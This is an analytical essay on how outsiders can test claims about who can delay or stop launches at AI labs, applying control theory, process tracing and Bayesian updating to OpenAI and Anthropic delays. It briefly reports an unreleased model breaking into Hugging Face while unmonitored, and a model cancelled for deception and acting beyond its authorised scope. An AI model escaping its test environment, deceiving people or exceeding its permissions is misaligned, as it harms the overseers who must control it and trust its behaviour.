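# Testing claims about who decides at AI labs against observed delays and launches

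## What does a map of who decides at an AI lab claim?

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, train the most capable AI models. Governments, customers and the public have an interest in knowing who inside these companies can hold a model back. The companies partly explain this in their safety frameworks, which are policies on what safeguards a model's dangerous abilities require and who judges whether those safeguards are good enough. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, lists internal and external oversight among the elements the policies share. Outsiders combine the frameworks with company filings and press reports to build an authority map, which is a reconstruction of who at a lab can approve, delay, stop or reverse which decisions. A control chain is a single path through the map, from the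 people who notice a problem to the people who can act on it.

A map of who decides at an AI lab consists of factual claims, which may be false. A lab may publish a procedure that its staff bypass under pressure, or an adviser without a vote may get their way every time. One check, though a difficult one, is to compare the map with what the lab does when a launch is delayed or work stops.

In August 2026, for example, OpenAI held back work on a model called Astra after concluding that it might have reached the "critical" threshold for cyberattack ability. During testing, one of the company's unreleased models had also broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI had paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) and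 put its largest training run on hold.

At least five explanations of who stopped the work fit the announcement, so they are observationally equivalent as far as this one event goes. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group, which reviews evidence on severe risks, may have asked for the pause. The chief executive may have ordered it before anyone asked. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, may have made the decision, since he explained events in public. There may have been little to decide, with staff simply following OpenAI's own framework, which calls for a halt in development at the critical level until the company has specified adequate safeguards. Or the break-in may have alarmed everyone, and no one still wanted to continue.

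### Control structures

Nancy Leveson, a systems safety engineer at MIT, developed a way to draw such arrangements in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). She treats accidents as failures of control, and uses a set of loops to describe an organisation that runs something dangerous. Each loop has a controlled process, which must stay within safe limits, and a controller who acts on it. The controller has a set of available actions, receives feedback on the process, and holds a model of it, meaning beliefs about its present state. The controller chooses actions based on those beliefs, whether or not they are right.

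Suppose a lab has trained a model and plans to release it next week. The controlled process is the model's path to the public, which consists of further training, testing, and who gets access. The controller is the executive who signs off. The executive can approve the release, postpone it, limit it to a few trusted customers, or withdraw the model afterwards. Feedback comes from test results, outside evaluators and alarms. If the testers find on Monday that the model can help someone build a weapon, but their report reaches the executive on Friday, the day after launch, the executive had the authority to stop the release but learned of the danger too late to use it. In a second loop above this one, the board controls the executive. The board can reverse the executive's decisions or dismiss the executive, and its feedback is mostly what the executive tells it.

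Leveson's method sorts unsafe control into a few kinds: a controller may fail to take a necessary action, take a harmful one, act too early or too late, or stop too soon. Anyone whose map of a lab shows that a person can stop a launch therefore also has to say what that person would learn, when they would learn it, and what order they could then give.

The Hugging Face break-in shows the difference. Constantin reported that OpenAI had not been running its monitoring on the model that escaped because, according to Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do. In Leveson's terms, the feedback was missing and the controller's beliefs were wrong, but the right to halt the work was intact. OpenAI then made new monitoring mandatory for reinforcement learning on its most capable models. The monitoring is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity and requires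 roughly 20% more computing. It may well change who can stop a run in time without changing who has the authority to decide.

### Formal and effective authority

In economics, Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997) makes a related distinction between the right to decide and actual control over decisions. Formal authority is the right to decide, as a written rule gives it to a person or body. Effective authority, which Aghion and Tirole call real authority, is the power to settle a decision in practice.

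In Aghion and Tirole's model, a chief has the formal right to choose a project, but a subordinate may know more. The chief learns enough to choose well with probability *E*, and the subordinate does so with probability *e*. An informed chief picks the project the chief likes best. An uninformed chief accepts an informed subordinate's proposal, provided their interests are not too far apart, because picking blindly could be disastrous. The subordinate therefore decides with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*. Suppose the chief learns enough to choose well on 20% of launches and the safety staff do on 90%. The safety staff then decide 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of launches, though they have no formal right to decide any. Aghion and Tirole add that closer checking by the chief gives the subordinate less reason to gather information, because the subordinate expects to lose the decision.

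This makes it quite plausible that an advisory group at a busy lab has more power than its written role suggests, but only while its interests are close to the chief executive's. The chief executive and the safety staff want much the same thing on a routine launch, and a recommendation goes through. On a contested launch, the chief executive knows the commercial stakes very well and may want something else, so the mechanism that gave the advisers their power stops working in the cases that people worry about. A long run of accepted recommendations is therefore poor evidence that the advisers could stop a launch the chief executive wanted.

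### The published decision rules

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the most explicit written chain of decision-making. Staff submit a report on the model's capabilities and, where a capability threshold is relevant, another on its safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, then recommends deployment, more testing or stronger safeguards. The chief executive or a designee makes all final decisions, including whether to accept any remaining risk. Leadership can also decide without the group, which in OpenAI's words "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". Leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms, as well as its chair, who has the final say within the group. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course.

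The group does make some decisions itself. It approves the descriptions of threats that OpenAI tests its models against, and it has the final say when it is unclear whether the framework covers a model. The second power could matter a good deal, because a model outside the framework skips the review.

OpenAI wrote these rules in April 2025 and was still applying the framework in September 2026, when its *Path to Astra* classified Astra as the company's first model at the critical level for cybersecurity. It had already announced a rewrite by then. Later that month, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documentation should be a condition for continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run, and said it was working on a framework to codify this. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* covers legal duties in California and the European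 Union and leaves the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. The people who supply the evidence may have changed more than the rules have. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026; OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) left the final decision on whether to proceed to two people: the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member in charge of carrying out the policy. Before proceeding, they had to share the decision with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside management that helps choose the board. This version of the policy took effect on 14 May 2025 and applied when the company released Claude Opus 4 later that month.

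Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026, keeps the same two deciders but has them notify the board and the Trust later. They now approve a Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months rather than with each new model, and inform the board and the Trust promptly after approving it. However, both the board and the Trust must approve the report if Anthropic justifies going ahead largely on the ground that other companies' models already impose similar risks. If the board heard of a decision only after a launch, that would therefore have been evidence of a breach in May 2025 but might be ordinary procedure in late 2026.

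The two versions also differ in how much they leave to judgement. In the 2025 text, Anthropic promised to restrict deployment and further scaling if it could not show that its safeguards met the required standard. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, traces that promise back to the policy's first version. The 2026 text relies mainly on weighing risks against benefits, with firm promises to delay only in certain competitive situations.

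| Rule | Who recommends | Who decides | Who is informed | Who can reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or designee | Board's Safety and Security Committee | Board |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Authors of the capability and safeguards reports | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and Trust, before the company proceeds | No one named |
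| Anthropic, July 2026 | No separate recommending body; internal experts draft the Risk Report | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; board and Trust must also approve if comparison with other labs plays a major role | Board and Trust, after approval | No one named |

Neither Anthropic version has a rule for disagreements between the chief executive and the officer. The officer's duties include approving deployment decisions, which reads like a veto if both must sign, but like a much weaker power if the chief executive can overrule or replace the officer. The text does not specify which applies.

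The Trust's position is also less clear than its public description. In July, when announcing the economist Ben Bernanke's appointment as a trustee, Anthropic (2026) described the Trust as a check on how the company develops and deploys AI. Under the policy of the same month, the Trust receives briefings, can request an outside review of a Risk Report and approves the choice of reviewers. It has no say over an ordinary launch. Its influence on who sits on the board may well matter more, but that influence works slowly. The board has stronger written authority over the policy than over launches, because it must approve any amendment. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group recommends amendments and leadership decides on them, as with other decisions.

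Google DeepMind and xAI have published less detailed accounts of who decides. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework required an "appropriate" corporate governance body to approve the safety case, a structured argument that the risks are acceptable, before general release of a model that had reached a capability threshold. It listed several internal councils as examples. Almost any delay is compatible with this rule because it doesn't specify which body decides. xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025 assigned responsibility for risks to "risk owners". This helps an outsider work out who is accountable for a risk, but it does little to show who sets a launch date.

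### Three claims that an event could contradict

A map is testable only if some event would count against it. Three claims about labs are common enough to be worth restating in testable form.

The first claim to consider is that the safety body has blocking power over launches, meaning it can prevent a release that others want to make. If the chief executive no longer wanted the release, the body's objection blocked nothing. If the claim is true, an outsider should at least occasionally see a launch that leadership wanted, on a date it had set, slip after the safety body objects and stay delayed until the lab meets the body's condition. The outsider should never see a release go ahead over a standing objection or while a test the body demanded is still running.

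A single release of that kind refutes the strong form of the claim. Someone may still claim that the body can usually block a launch, but then they should name the exceptions in advance. A delay after an objection is weaker evidence for the claim, because its weight depends on how much more probable the delay is if the body has the power than if it does not (the likelihood ratio). Under OpenAI's written rule, the group has no formal veto, so only its effective authority is left to test. Anthropic's nearest equivalent is the Responsible Scaling Officer, and a launch that the officer had refused to approve would be decisive.

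The claim that the chief executive decides after advice has two parts, that the chief executive decides and that the advice comes first, and either could be false on its own. If the first part is true, the chief executive should sometimes launch a model that the advisers wanted to hold, and sometimes delay one when the advisers had not asked for a delay. Nobody lower down should be able to hold back a model that the chief executive insists on releasing, or to release one that the chief executive has refused. Perfect agreement between the chief executive and the advisers over many launches would not refute the claim, but it would raise the possibility, from Aghion and Tirole's model, that the advisers make the choice and the chief executive only approves it.

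The other half of the claim concerns timing. If the map is right, a recommendation should come before the decision, and no launch date should be irrevocably set before the advisers have reported. This is stricter than OpenAI's rule, which lets leadership act without the Safety Advisory Group, so a launch without advice would contradict the map without breaking the rule. A decision by another executive may still be consistent with the rule, because the chief executive can designate someone.

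The claim that the board can reverse management's decisions is the hardest to disprove, because the board may hold that power for years without using it. Executives who expect a reversal may never propose a launch, which leaves no public trace. If the board does reverse a decision, an outsider should see management announce or begin something and then undo it against its own stated preference. It would count against the claim if management carried on after the board told it to stop, or if the board learned of a decision only when it was too late to change it.

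How long a lab has to reverse a launch depends on the release. A lab can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, although it cannot undo what users have already done with it. It cannot recall a model once people have downloaded its weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. A board that hears about such a release afterwards has no useful power to reverse it, whatever the lab's framework says. A map based only on a lab's written policy can also miss a power that exists. Anthropic's policy names no one who can reverse a launch, but the company is a Delaware corporation, and Delaware law puts a corporation's business under the direction of its board.

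## How much can one event tell an outsider about who decides?

Most delays and launches, like OpenAI's pause on Astra, fit several authority maps about equally well, so an outsider can usually learn little from one event about who decides. Political scientists face the same problem when they try to explain a single war or tax reform. They can't rerun the case, and the people who were there may have reasons to slant their accounts. Political scientists therefore use process tracing, which *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) defines as the systematic examination of diagnostic evidence in light of the investigator's hypotheses. The investigator lists the rival explanations, works out what traces each would have left, and looks for the traces that would distinguish them.

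Collier puts careful description first, because explaining a sequence requires knowing how things stood at each step. For a delayed model, that means finding out what date the lab had set and how firm it was, when the test results arrived, who saw them, when anyone objected, and what changed between the old date and the new one. An outsider may have only the two dates and the company's one-sentence explanation.

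### Van Evera's four tests

In 1997 the political scientist Stephen Van Evera sorted tests of a hypothesis into four types. They differ in whether the hypothesis must pass to survive, and in whether passing is enough to establish it. The examples below use invented evidence to test the hypothesis that a lab's safety body blocked a launch that the chief executive wanted.

Straw-in-the-wind evidence is neither necessary nor sufficient to establish a hypothesis. Suppose the safety body held an unscheduled meeting two days before the delay. Such a meeting is a little more likely if the body was about to block the launch, but safety staff also meet at short notice before launches that go ahead. The meeting slightly supports the hypothesis that the body blocked the launch, and its absence would slightly weaken it.

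A hoop test is one that a hypothesis must pass to remain possible. The hypothesis that the safety body blocked the launch fails if the body first objected after the chief executive had already postponed the launch, so an outsider who can date both events may be able to rule it out. If the objection came first, the hypothesis remains possible but gains little support, because the order of events would be the same if the chief executive had read the objection, agreed with it and chosen to wait.

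Smoking-gun evidence is enough to establish a hypothesis, though the hypothesis can be true without it. If the hypothesis is that a lab's safety body can delay a launch, an example would be a message, sent before the delay is public, in which the chief executive complains to a colleague that the model would be out by now if the safety body had signed off. Hardly anything else would explain such a message. Not finding one is only weak evidence against the hypothesis, because companies rarely publish executives' messages.

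A doubly decisive test either confirms a claim or rules it out. Complete and honest minutes of the meeting that fixed the launch date might provide one. The body blocked the launch if the minutes show that the chief executive argued for launching and the body's refusal ended the discussion, and it didn't if they show anything else. Collier notes that single tests this strong are rare in social science, although several weaker tests together can sometimes be as decisive.

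Collier illustrates the tests with "Silver Blaze", a Sherlock Holmes story about the death of a racehorse trainer. Hoop tests rule out the human suspects, which leaves the horse. Elimination works only if the true explanation is on the list, and a detective who considered only people would have missed the horse. Similarly, an outsider who rules out the safety body and the chief executive as the cause of a delay may not have considered that the lab was short of computing capacity that month.

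The labels also depend on what the outsider assumes. The hoop test above relies on the date of the objection. If the safety body's chair could have objected by telephone a week before the memo, a memo dated after the delay no longer rules out the claim, and the test is only a straw-in-the-wind test.

### Putting odds on the evidence

Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, argue that the four categories are unnecessary. Evidence favours one hypothesis over another to a greater or lesser degree, and Bayes' rule covers every case. For two rival hypotheses H₁ and H₂ and a piece of evidence E, the rule in its odds form is:

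P(H₁ | E) / P(H₂ | E) = [P(H₁) / P(H₂)] × [P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂)]

The vertical bar means "given". The left side is the odds after seeing the evidence, which equal the prior odds (what the outsider believed beforehand) multiplied by the likelihood ratio. To estimate a likelihood, the outsider assumes the hypothesis is true and judges how surprising the evidence would be. All of these probabilities also depend on background knowledge, which the formula omits for brevity.

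Van Evera's tests then become special cases. Suppose dated documents show that the objection came first in 98% of cases where the safety body blocked a launch (the other 2% allows for misdated documents) and in 60% of cases where the chief executive chose the delay. Finding that the objection came first multiplies the odds on blocking by only 98/60, or about 1.6. Finding that it came second divides them by 20, because it does so in 2% of blocked launches and 40% of the other delays. This is a hoop test because failing it changes the odds much more than passing it does. For the complaining message, suppose an outsider would find one in 20% of blocked launches and 0.2% of other delays. Finding one multiplies the odds by 100, while not finding one multiplies them by 0.8.

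Fairfield and Charman recommend measuring the weight of evidence in decibels, calculated as ten times the base-10 logarithm of the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 10 is 10 decibels, and a ratio of 100 is 20. They cite the statistician I. J. Good, who thought that people cannot reliably judge differences finer than about one decibel, which is the step from even odds to 5:4. They suggest treating about 30 decibels, a ratio of 1,000, as decisive. An earlier author's example of a "smoking gun" is weak on that scale. Its likelihoods were 0.2 and 0.05, which Fairfield and Charman point out comes to only 6 decibels.

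They also insist on comparing a hypothesis with specific rivals instead of its negation. Suppose the police find a suspect's glove at a murder scene. The glove is quite likely to be there if a bitter ex-spouse committed the murder and framed the suspect, but unlikely if a stranger did it, so we can't say how likely it is given only that "someone else did it". "The safety body did not block the launch" has the same problem, because it could be true if the chief executive chose to wait, if the model was unfinished, or if there was never a firm date.

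The rival explanations should also exclude one another, which is a problem when a model can be both unfinished and unsafe. A *2019 Addendum* to Collier's article discusses work by Zaks, who argues that competing explanations often overlap or include one another. Fairfield and Charman address this by dividing the possibilities according to how much each cause contributed. For presidents who broke campaign promises partly for the voters' good and partly for private gain, they distinguish five hypotheses, ranging from mostly one motive to mostly the other. Explanations for a lab's delay could be divided in the same way, but this would require guessing more numbers.

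### A delay and a launch

Suppose an outsider is weighing three maps of one lab. On the blocking map, a safety body can prevent a launch. On the chief-executive map, the chief executive decides after hearing advice. On the readiness map, the launch date depends on when the product is ready, and safety is only the reason the company gives. The outsider starts with probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, respectively. These numbers and those that follow are illustrative and describe no actual lab.

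The lab then postpones a model and attributes the delay to safety. We assume this event has a probability of 0.5 on the blocking map, 0.4 on the chief-executive map and 0.2 on the readiness map. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.15, 0.20 and 0.04, which add up to 0.39. Dividing each product by that total gives new probabilities of about 0.38, 0.51 and 0.10.

An outsider who favoured the chief-executive map still favours it, with almost the same confidence. The event halved the probability of the readiness map but gave almost no evidence about whether the safety body has any power. The likelihood ratio between the blocking map and the chief-executive map is 0.5/0.4, or 1.25. This is about one decibel, roughly the smallest difference that Good thought anyone could judge.

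Suppose instead that the lab launches a model over the safety body's recorded objection, and that the likelihoods are 0.02, 0.3 and 0.4. The blocking map gets 0.02 rather than zero because the record may be wrong, or the body may have withdrawn its objection in private. With the same priors, the products are 0.006, 0.15 and 0.08, and the new probabilities are about 0.03, 0.64 and 0.34. The odds for the chief-executive map against the blocking map rise from 5:3 to 25:1.

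The launch is much stronger evidence than the delay because it would be very unlikely under one of the maps, whereas a delay is compatible with all three. Even so, a ratio of 15 between the chief-executive map and the blocking map is only about 12 decibels, well short of what Fairfield and Charman would call decisive.

The inputs are guesses, so it matters which conclusions hold when the guesses change. Each cell below gives the probabilities of the blocking, chief-executive and readiness maps, in that order.

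| Inputs | After a delay attributed to safety | After a launch over an objection |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.38 / 0.51 / 0.10 | 0.03 / 0.64 / 0.34 |
| Equal priors of one third | 0.45 / 0.36 / 0.18 | 0.03 / 0.42 / 0.56 |
| Priors of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 | 0.68 / 0.27 / 0.05 | 0.08 / 0.63 / 0.28 |
| Original priors, less reliable evidence | 0.35 / 0.47 / 0.19 | 0.12 / 0.58 / 0.31 |

In the last row, the lab is more willing to use safety as an excuse, so the likelihood of the delay on the readiness map rises from 0.2 to 0.4. Reports of objections are also less trustworthy, so the likelihood of the launch on the blocking map rises from 0.02 to 0.1.

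After the launch, the blocking map's probability is 0.12 or lower in every row, even for an outsider who began at 0.6, so the conclusion that this map is unlikely is fairly robust. The ranking of the other two maps depends on the priors and flips when they are equal, because a launch over an objection is about as likely under either map. After the delay, the leading map is the one the outsider favoured beforehand or, with equal priors, the one under which the delay was slightly more likely. For the delay to raise the blocking map's probability from 0.3 to 0.5, its likelihood under that map would have to be 0.8, with the other two likelihoods unchanged.

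The launch is weaker evidence against the blocking map if the safety body never really objected. If journalists call any worried email an "objection", an apparent launch over an objection might have a probability of 0.2 even at a lab where the safety body can block. The probability of the blocking map would then fall only from 0.30 to 0.21. An outsider with an afternoon to spend on the case would do better to find out what the safety body wrote, and whether the body ever withdrew it, than to refine the priors.

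Evidence from delays can add up, but slowly. If each delay favours the blocking map over the chief-executive map by a factor of 1.25, and the delays are independent, it takes thirteen to raise the odds for the blocking map from 3:5 to at least 10:1. One launch over a recorded objection then brings those odds back below even.

Critics can fairly object that all this lends false precision to guesswork. Fairfield and Charman concede that assigning numbers to qualitative evidence is largely arbitrary, and *Understanding Bayesianism*, a later reply to critics, responds to doubts about whether the method is worth the trouble. For lab decisions, the method is probably most useful for locating disagreements. Two people who interpret the same delay differently can find out whether they started from different priors or disagree about how often the lab would cite safety when the product was late. They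 can investigate the second possibility by checking the lab's earlier excuses. Fairfield and Charman also suggest publishing the likelihood ratios and letting readers supply their own priors, which suits cases where people disagree most about the priors.

### When two maps predict the same events

When the likelihood ratio is 1, an event gives an outsider no reason to change their view, whatever their priors. Political scientists ran into this problem in a long dispute over whether the US Congress controls the federal agencies that carry out its laws. Many scholars thought the agencies largely ran themselves, because Congress seldom held oversight hearings, gave agency budgets and appointments only perfunctory attention, and often knew little about what the agencies did.

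Weingast and Moran (1982), in *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy*, replied that the same facts fit a Congress firmly in control. If an agency knows what its congressional committee wants and that the committee can cut its budget or call its chairman to a hearing, it will mostly comply. The committee then has little reason to hold hearings. An outsider should expect rare oversight under either theory, so observing it cannot show which one is right.

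Weingast and Moran therefore looked for a situation in which the theories predict different outcomes, and found one in the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices. After the 1976 election, only two of the six members of the Senate subcommittee that oversaw the FTC had served on it before. They measured members' support for consumer activism using ratings by Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal advocacy group. These ratings alone predicted 82% of senators' votes on FTC matters. Between 1977 and 1979, the subcommittee's average rating fell from 57 to 26, while the average for the whole Senate fell only from 46 to 38. A shift like that should change the FTC's policy if Congress controls the agency, but not if the agency is independent.

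In 1979 the Senate held angry hearings on the FTC, and over the next two years Congress halted some of the agency's best-known investigations. Most observers thought Congress was finally reining in a runaway agency, but Weingast and Moran argued that a new subcommittee was reversing what the old one had asked for. They found that between 1964 and 1976 the FTC brought a larger share of its cases under the Truth-in-Lending Act, a consumer protection law, when the subcommittee's ratings were higher. *Bureaucratic Discretion or Congressional Control* (Weingast and Moran, 1983) developed the argument into a formal test of the two theories.

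However, the statistics are less conclusive than the story. They stop in 1976, before the turnover, so the fall in such cases after 1977 is only a prediction in the 1982 article. A committee's views and an agency's caseload would also be correlated if public enthusiasm for consumer protection influenced both.

The political scientist Terry Moe published a critical assessment of the "congressional dominance" theory in 1987. Whittington and Carpenter (2003), in *Executive Power in American Institutional Development*, quote his remark that such control "may make legislators happy" but doesn't necessarily explain why agencies behave as they do. They argue that presidents and agencies have goals and sources of power that Congress did not give them. When Congress goes along with an executive action, it may have delegated the decision or given in because resisting was too hard. To tell whether the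 executive mattered, Whittington and Carpenter ask whether the timing, form or occurrence of a change would have been different without unprompted action by the executive. The same question can be asked about a delayed launch, since a safety body may alter a release (by restricting who gets access, for example) without stopping it.

An outsider can tell more clearly who decides when two sides openly want different things and one of them prevails. In one of Whittington and Carpenter's examples, Congress funded a larger Air Force than President Truman had requested, and Truman refused to spend the money. Richard Nixon later withheld funds on a much larger scale. Congress responded with a 1974 law restricting the practice, after which the withheld share of the federal budget fell from nearly 9% to under 2%. An observer could learn more about who controlled spending from these clashes than from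 years in which the president and Congress agreed on a budget.

At a lab, the possibilities for a launch decision look like this:

| Safety body wants | Chief executive wants | Outcome if the body can block | Outcome if the chief executive decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | Launch | Launch | Launch |
| Delay | Delay | Delay | Delay |
| Launch | Delay | Delay | Delay |
| Delay | Launch | Delay | Launch |

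The two maps differ only in the bottom row. When the chief executive alone wants to wait, the launch is delayed on both maps, because the safety body can block a launch but cannot force one. If the safety body and the chief executive always agree, every outcome has the same probability on both maps, so even a hundred launches would not show who would win a disagreement.

Suppose that on one launch in twenty, the safety body wants a delay and the chief executive doesn't. There is then a 36% chance that twenty launches in a row include no such case. Even when one occurs, an outsider who sees only the delay can't tell it from other delays. Suppose also that both want a delay on 20% of launches and the chief executive alone wants one on 5%. Delays then occur on 30% of launches if the body can block them and 25% if it can't, so the likelihood ratio for a delay is 1.2, close to the 1.25 in the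 example above. A credible account of what the chief executive wanted beforehand would be stronger evidence of who decides than several more delays.

Agreement can also result from how a lab chooses its staff. Michael Pertschuk, who became chairman of the FTC in 1977, had been chief of staff of the Senate committee whose subcommittee oversaw the agency, so the agency's agreement with the senators who had shaped its agenda was hardly surprising. If OpenAI's leadership appoints people who share its views to the Safety Advisory Group, the two will seldom disagree, whatever power the group would have in a dispute. Outsiders may also miss disagreements because people who expect to lose a dispute don't start one, and no single visible event can correct for that selection.

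Visible activity can be a sign of weak influence. Clinton, Lewis and Selin (2014) note in *Influencing the Bureaucracy* that Congress may oversee agencies most actively in public where it has failed to get its way quietly. Likewise, a safety body that objects publicly may have already lost the argument in private.

They got round the problem by asking insiders. They surveyed federal executives in 128 agencies and bureaus about how much influence the White House, congressional committees and others had over policy in 2007 and 2008, and 2,225 people responded, a third of those approached. They found that Congress was weaker relative to the White House where more committees were involved. Such a survey records perceptions, which may be mistaken. But an executive who believes that a committee can punish the agency will act on that belief, and much the same is presumably true of a lab employee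 deciding whether to propose a launch.

### Announcements and repeated reports

The person who announces a decision may not have made it, because a company may choose a spokesperson for their technical knowledge or reputation. Jakub Pachocki, for example, announced the pause on Astra. If OpenAI would have asked him to explain the pause no matter who had ordered it, his appearance is equally probable on every map of who decides, and the likelihood ratio is 1.

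Fairfield and Charman avoid this error by treating the evidence as "source S stated X" rather than as X itself. In their example, a president's adviser tells a researcher that Congress agreed to a pension reform after the president appealed to the public. The adviser has little reason to say otherwise if the appeal did move Congress, but a strong reason to give the same account if the president's chief of staff bribed members of Congress. Because the incentive to mislead depends on which hypothesis is true, a general rating of the adviser's honesty is not enough.

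For a lab, the evidence is therefore the company's statement that it delayed the launch for safety. On the readiness map, suppose that half of all launches slip and the company blames safety for 40% of the slips, which gives the likelihood of 0.2 used above. The figure would be higher at a lab whose customers and regulators reward caution, and lower at one that worries about looking dangerous. A statement that embarrasses the speaker is stronger evidence. If a chief executive admitted to having wanted the launch and been overruled, that would be hard to explain unless it were true or the chief executive stood to gain from making the lab's safety body look strong.

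The other common error is to count several reports of one event as independent evidence. For two pieces of evidence, the rule is:

P(E₁ and E₂ | H) = P(E₁ | H) × P(E₂ | E₁ and H)

The last term is the probability of the second report given the first. Suppose a newspaper reports that the safety body forced a delay, and such a report is three times as likely if the body can block a launch as if the chief executive decides. If these are the only two possibilities, prior odds of 3:5 that the body can block become 9:5, or a probability of 64%. Two other outlets then carry the story. Treating their reports as independent evidence, each with its own factor of three, would raise the probability to 94%. But if both outlets were repeating the newspaper, they would have published whether or not the story was true, so the probability should stay at 64%.

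Two reporters with separate sources are better than one, but Fairfield and Charman warn that whether the sources are independent depends on the hypothesis. If the company briefed both reporters to make itself look responsible, the second article is almost certain once the first exists, so the match between them is not evidence against a briefing. If two employees leaked without consulting each other, their accounts would be less likely to match if the story were false. An outsider has to estimate the probability of the second article separately under each hypothesis.

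An outsider can double count the company's own documents in the same way. A blog post, a model card and an interview may all repeat one sentence that the communications staff approved. The lab's written framework can also be counted twice. If an outsider gave the chief-executive map a prior of 0.5 because under that framework the chief executive decides, they have already used the framework and cannot cite it again as evidence when the next launch is late.

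## What do postponed and cancelled releases show about who can block a launch?

A missed launch date at least gives outsiders a definite event to explain. OpenAI postponed an open-weight model twice in the summer of 2025, and in September 2026 it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra shortly before the model was due. Two months later, Anthropic announced that it had paused some releases and put off training its next generation of models. The companies gave safety as the reason for all of these except the first open-weight delay.

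Any postponed or cancelled release could be explained by the blocking map (a safety body stopped the launch), the chief-executive map (the chief executive chose to wait) or the readiness map (the product wasn't ready).

| Event | Stated reason | Who spoke | Who decided, as reported | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model, June 2025 | Unexpected research result | Sam Altman, chief executive | OpenAI ("we") | New date in mid-July |
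| Open-weight model, July 2025 | More safety tests | Altman and Aidan Clark, a head of research | OpenAI ("we") | Release on 5 August |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 28 September 2026 | Deception; acting beyond authorised scope | Saachi Jain, head of safety systems | OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November |
| Anthropic's release pause, announced 30 November 2026 | Misuse classifiers below standard | Dario Amodei, chief executive | Anthropic ("we") | Pause lasts until the classifiers improve |
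| Anthropic's training delay, announced 30 November 2026 | Security of the weights; alignment | Amodei | Anthropic ("we") | Review in January |

### OpenAI's open-weight model

OpenAI had not released an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, since GPT-2. Altman admitted in January 2025 that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about openness (Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*). The Chinese lab DeepSeek had just had great success with its own open models. In March, Altman began talking about a new open model from OpenAI.

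OpenAI first aimed to release its open-weight model in June. That month Altman wrote on X that it would arrive "later this summer but not June", because the research team had done something "unexpected and quite amazing" that needed more time. Tech.co's *OpenAI Delays Open-Weight AI Model for 'Something Amazing'* (2025) quoted the post and raised the possibility of a less flattering motive, since Meta, DeepSeek and xAI all had open-weight models by then and OpenAI was under pressure to offer something competitive.

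Altman also called off the next launch date, in the week of 14 July, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025). He said the team needed more time for safety tests, especially to review "high-risk areas", and that he did not know how long this would take. Clark called the model "phenomenal" but said the standards for an open release were high. "This one can't be deprecated," he wrote, meaning that OpenAI could not retire it later. OpenAI released two models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b, on 5 August, about three weeks after the missed date.

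OpenAI described the safety tests in a model card and a research paper. According to the card, testers first ran the company's standard evaluations on the larger model in the areas its Preparedness Framework tracks, which are biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. The model stayed below the framework's "High" level, at which OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before release. That result covers only the model as OpenAI shipped it. People who download the weights can train it further, which may remove its refusals or add dangerous skills.

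OpenAI's researchers therefore took the role of an attacker, using a method that Wallace and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, call malicious fine-tuning. For biology, they gave the model a web browser and used reinforcement learning to train it on tasks related to creating a biological threat. For cyberattacks, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, in which players break into a prepared system to find hidden text. The retrained versions still did worse than o3, an OpenAI model that the company had rated below High in both areas. They were slightly better at biology than existing open-weight models, but the researchers judged that the release would not substantially advance what such models could do.

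The Safety Advisory Group reviewed these experiments and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, even after the hostile training. Wallace and colleagues write that their results contributed to the decision to release the model.

This is the only delay for which the company has published the group's conclusion. If the group had found that the retrained model reached High, OpenAI would have needed safeguards that still worked after a stranger had downloaded the weights, and nobody knows how to build those reliably. Altman could have overruled the group under the written rules, but he would have been overruling it on a release he couldn't reverse. The group was therefore in a strong position to stop the launch. But according to the card, the group cleared the model, so outsiders can tell that it had a place in the control chain but not what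 would have happened if it had refused.

The card also doesn't show who wanted the extra tests in July. The group may have told Altman that there was too little evidence on high-risk areas, which would fit the blocking map if he had been determined to launch on time. He may equally have decided on his own that the company's first irreversible release in years justified a three-week delay. Almost any executive would accept the reason for caution that Clark gave.

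The readiness map remains plausible. Clark spoke of high standards for the release in general, which could include the model's quality. Goldman describes the launch as clearly a strategic response to open-source competition, and reports that OpenAI declined to compare its models with the Chinese ones on benchmarks. A company worried about such comparisons might well want a few more weeks to improve its model, and would be unlikely to say so publicly. However, OpenAI published substantial safety experiments, so it probably did not invent the safety work, although much of that work could have been under way before July and might have been finished by the original launch date.

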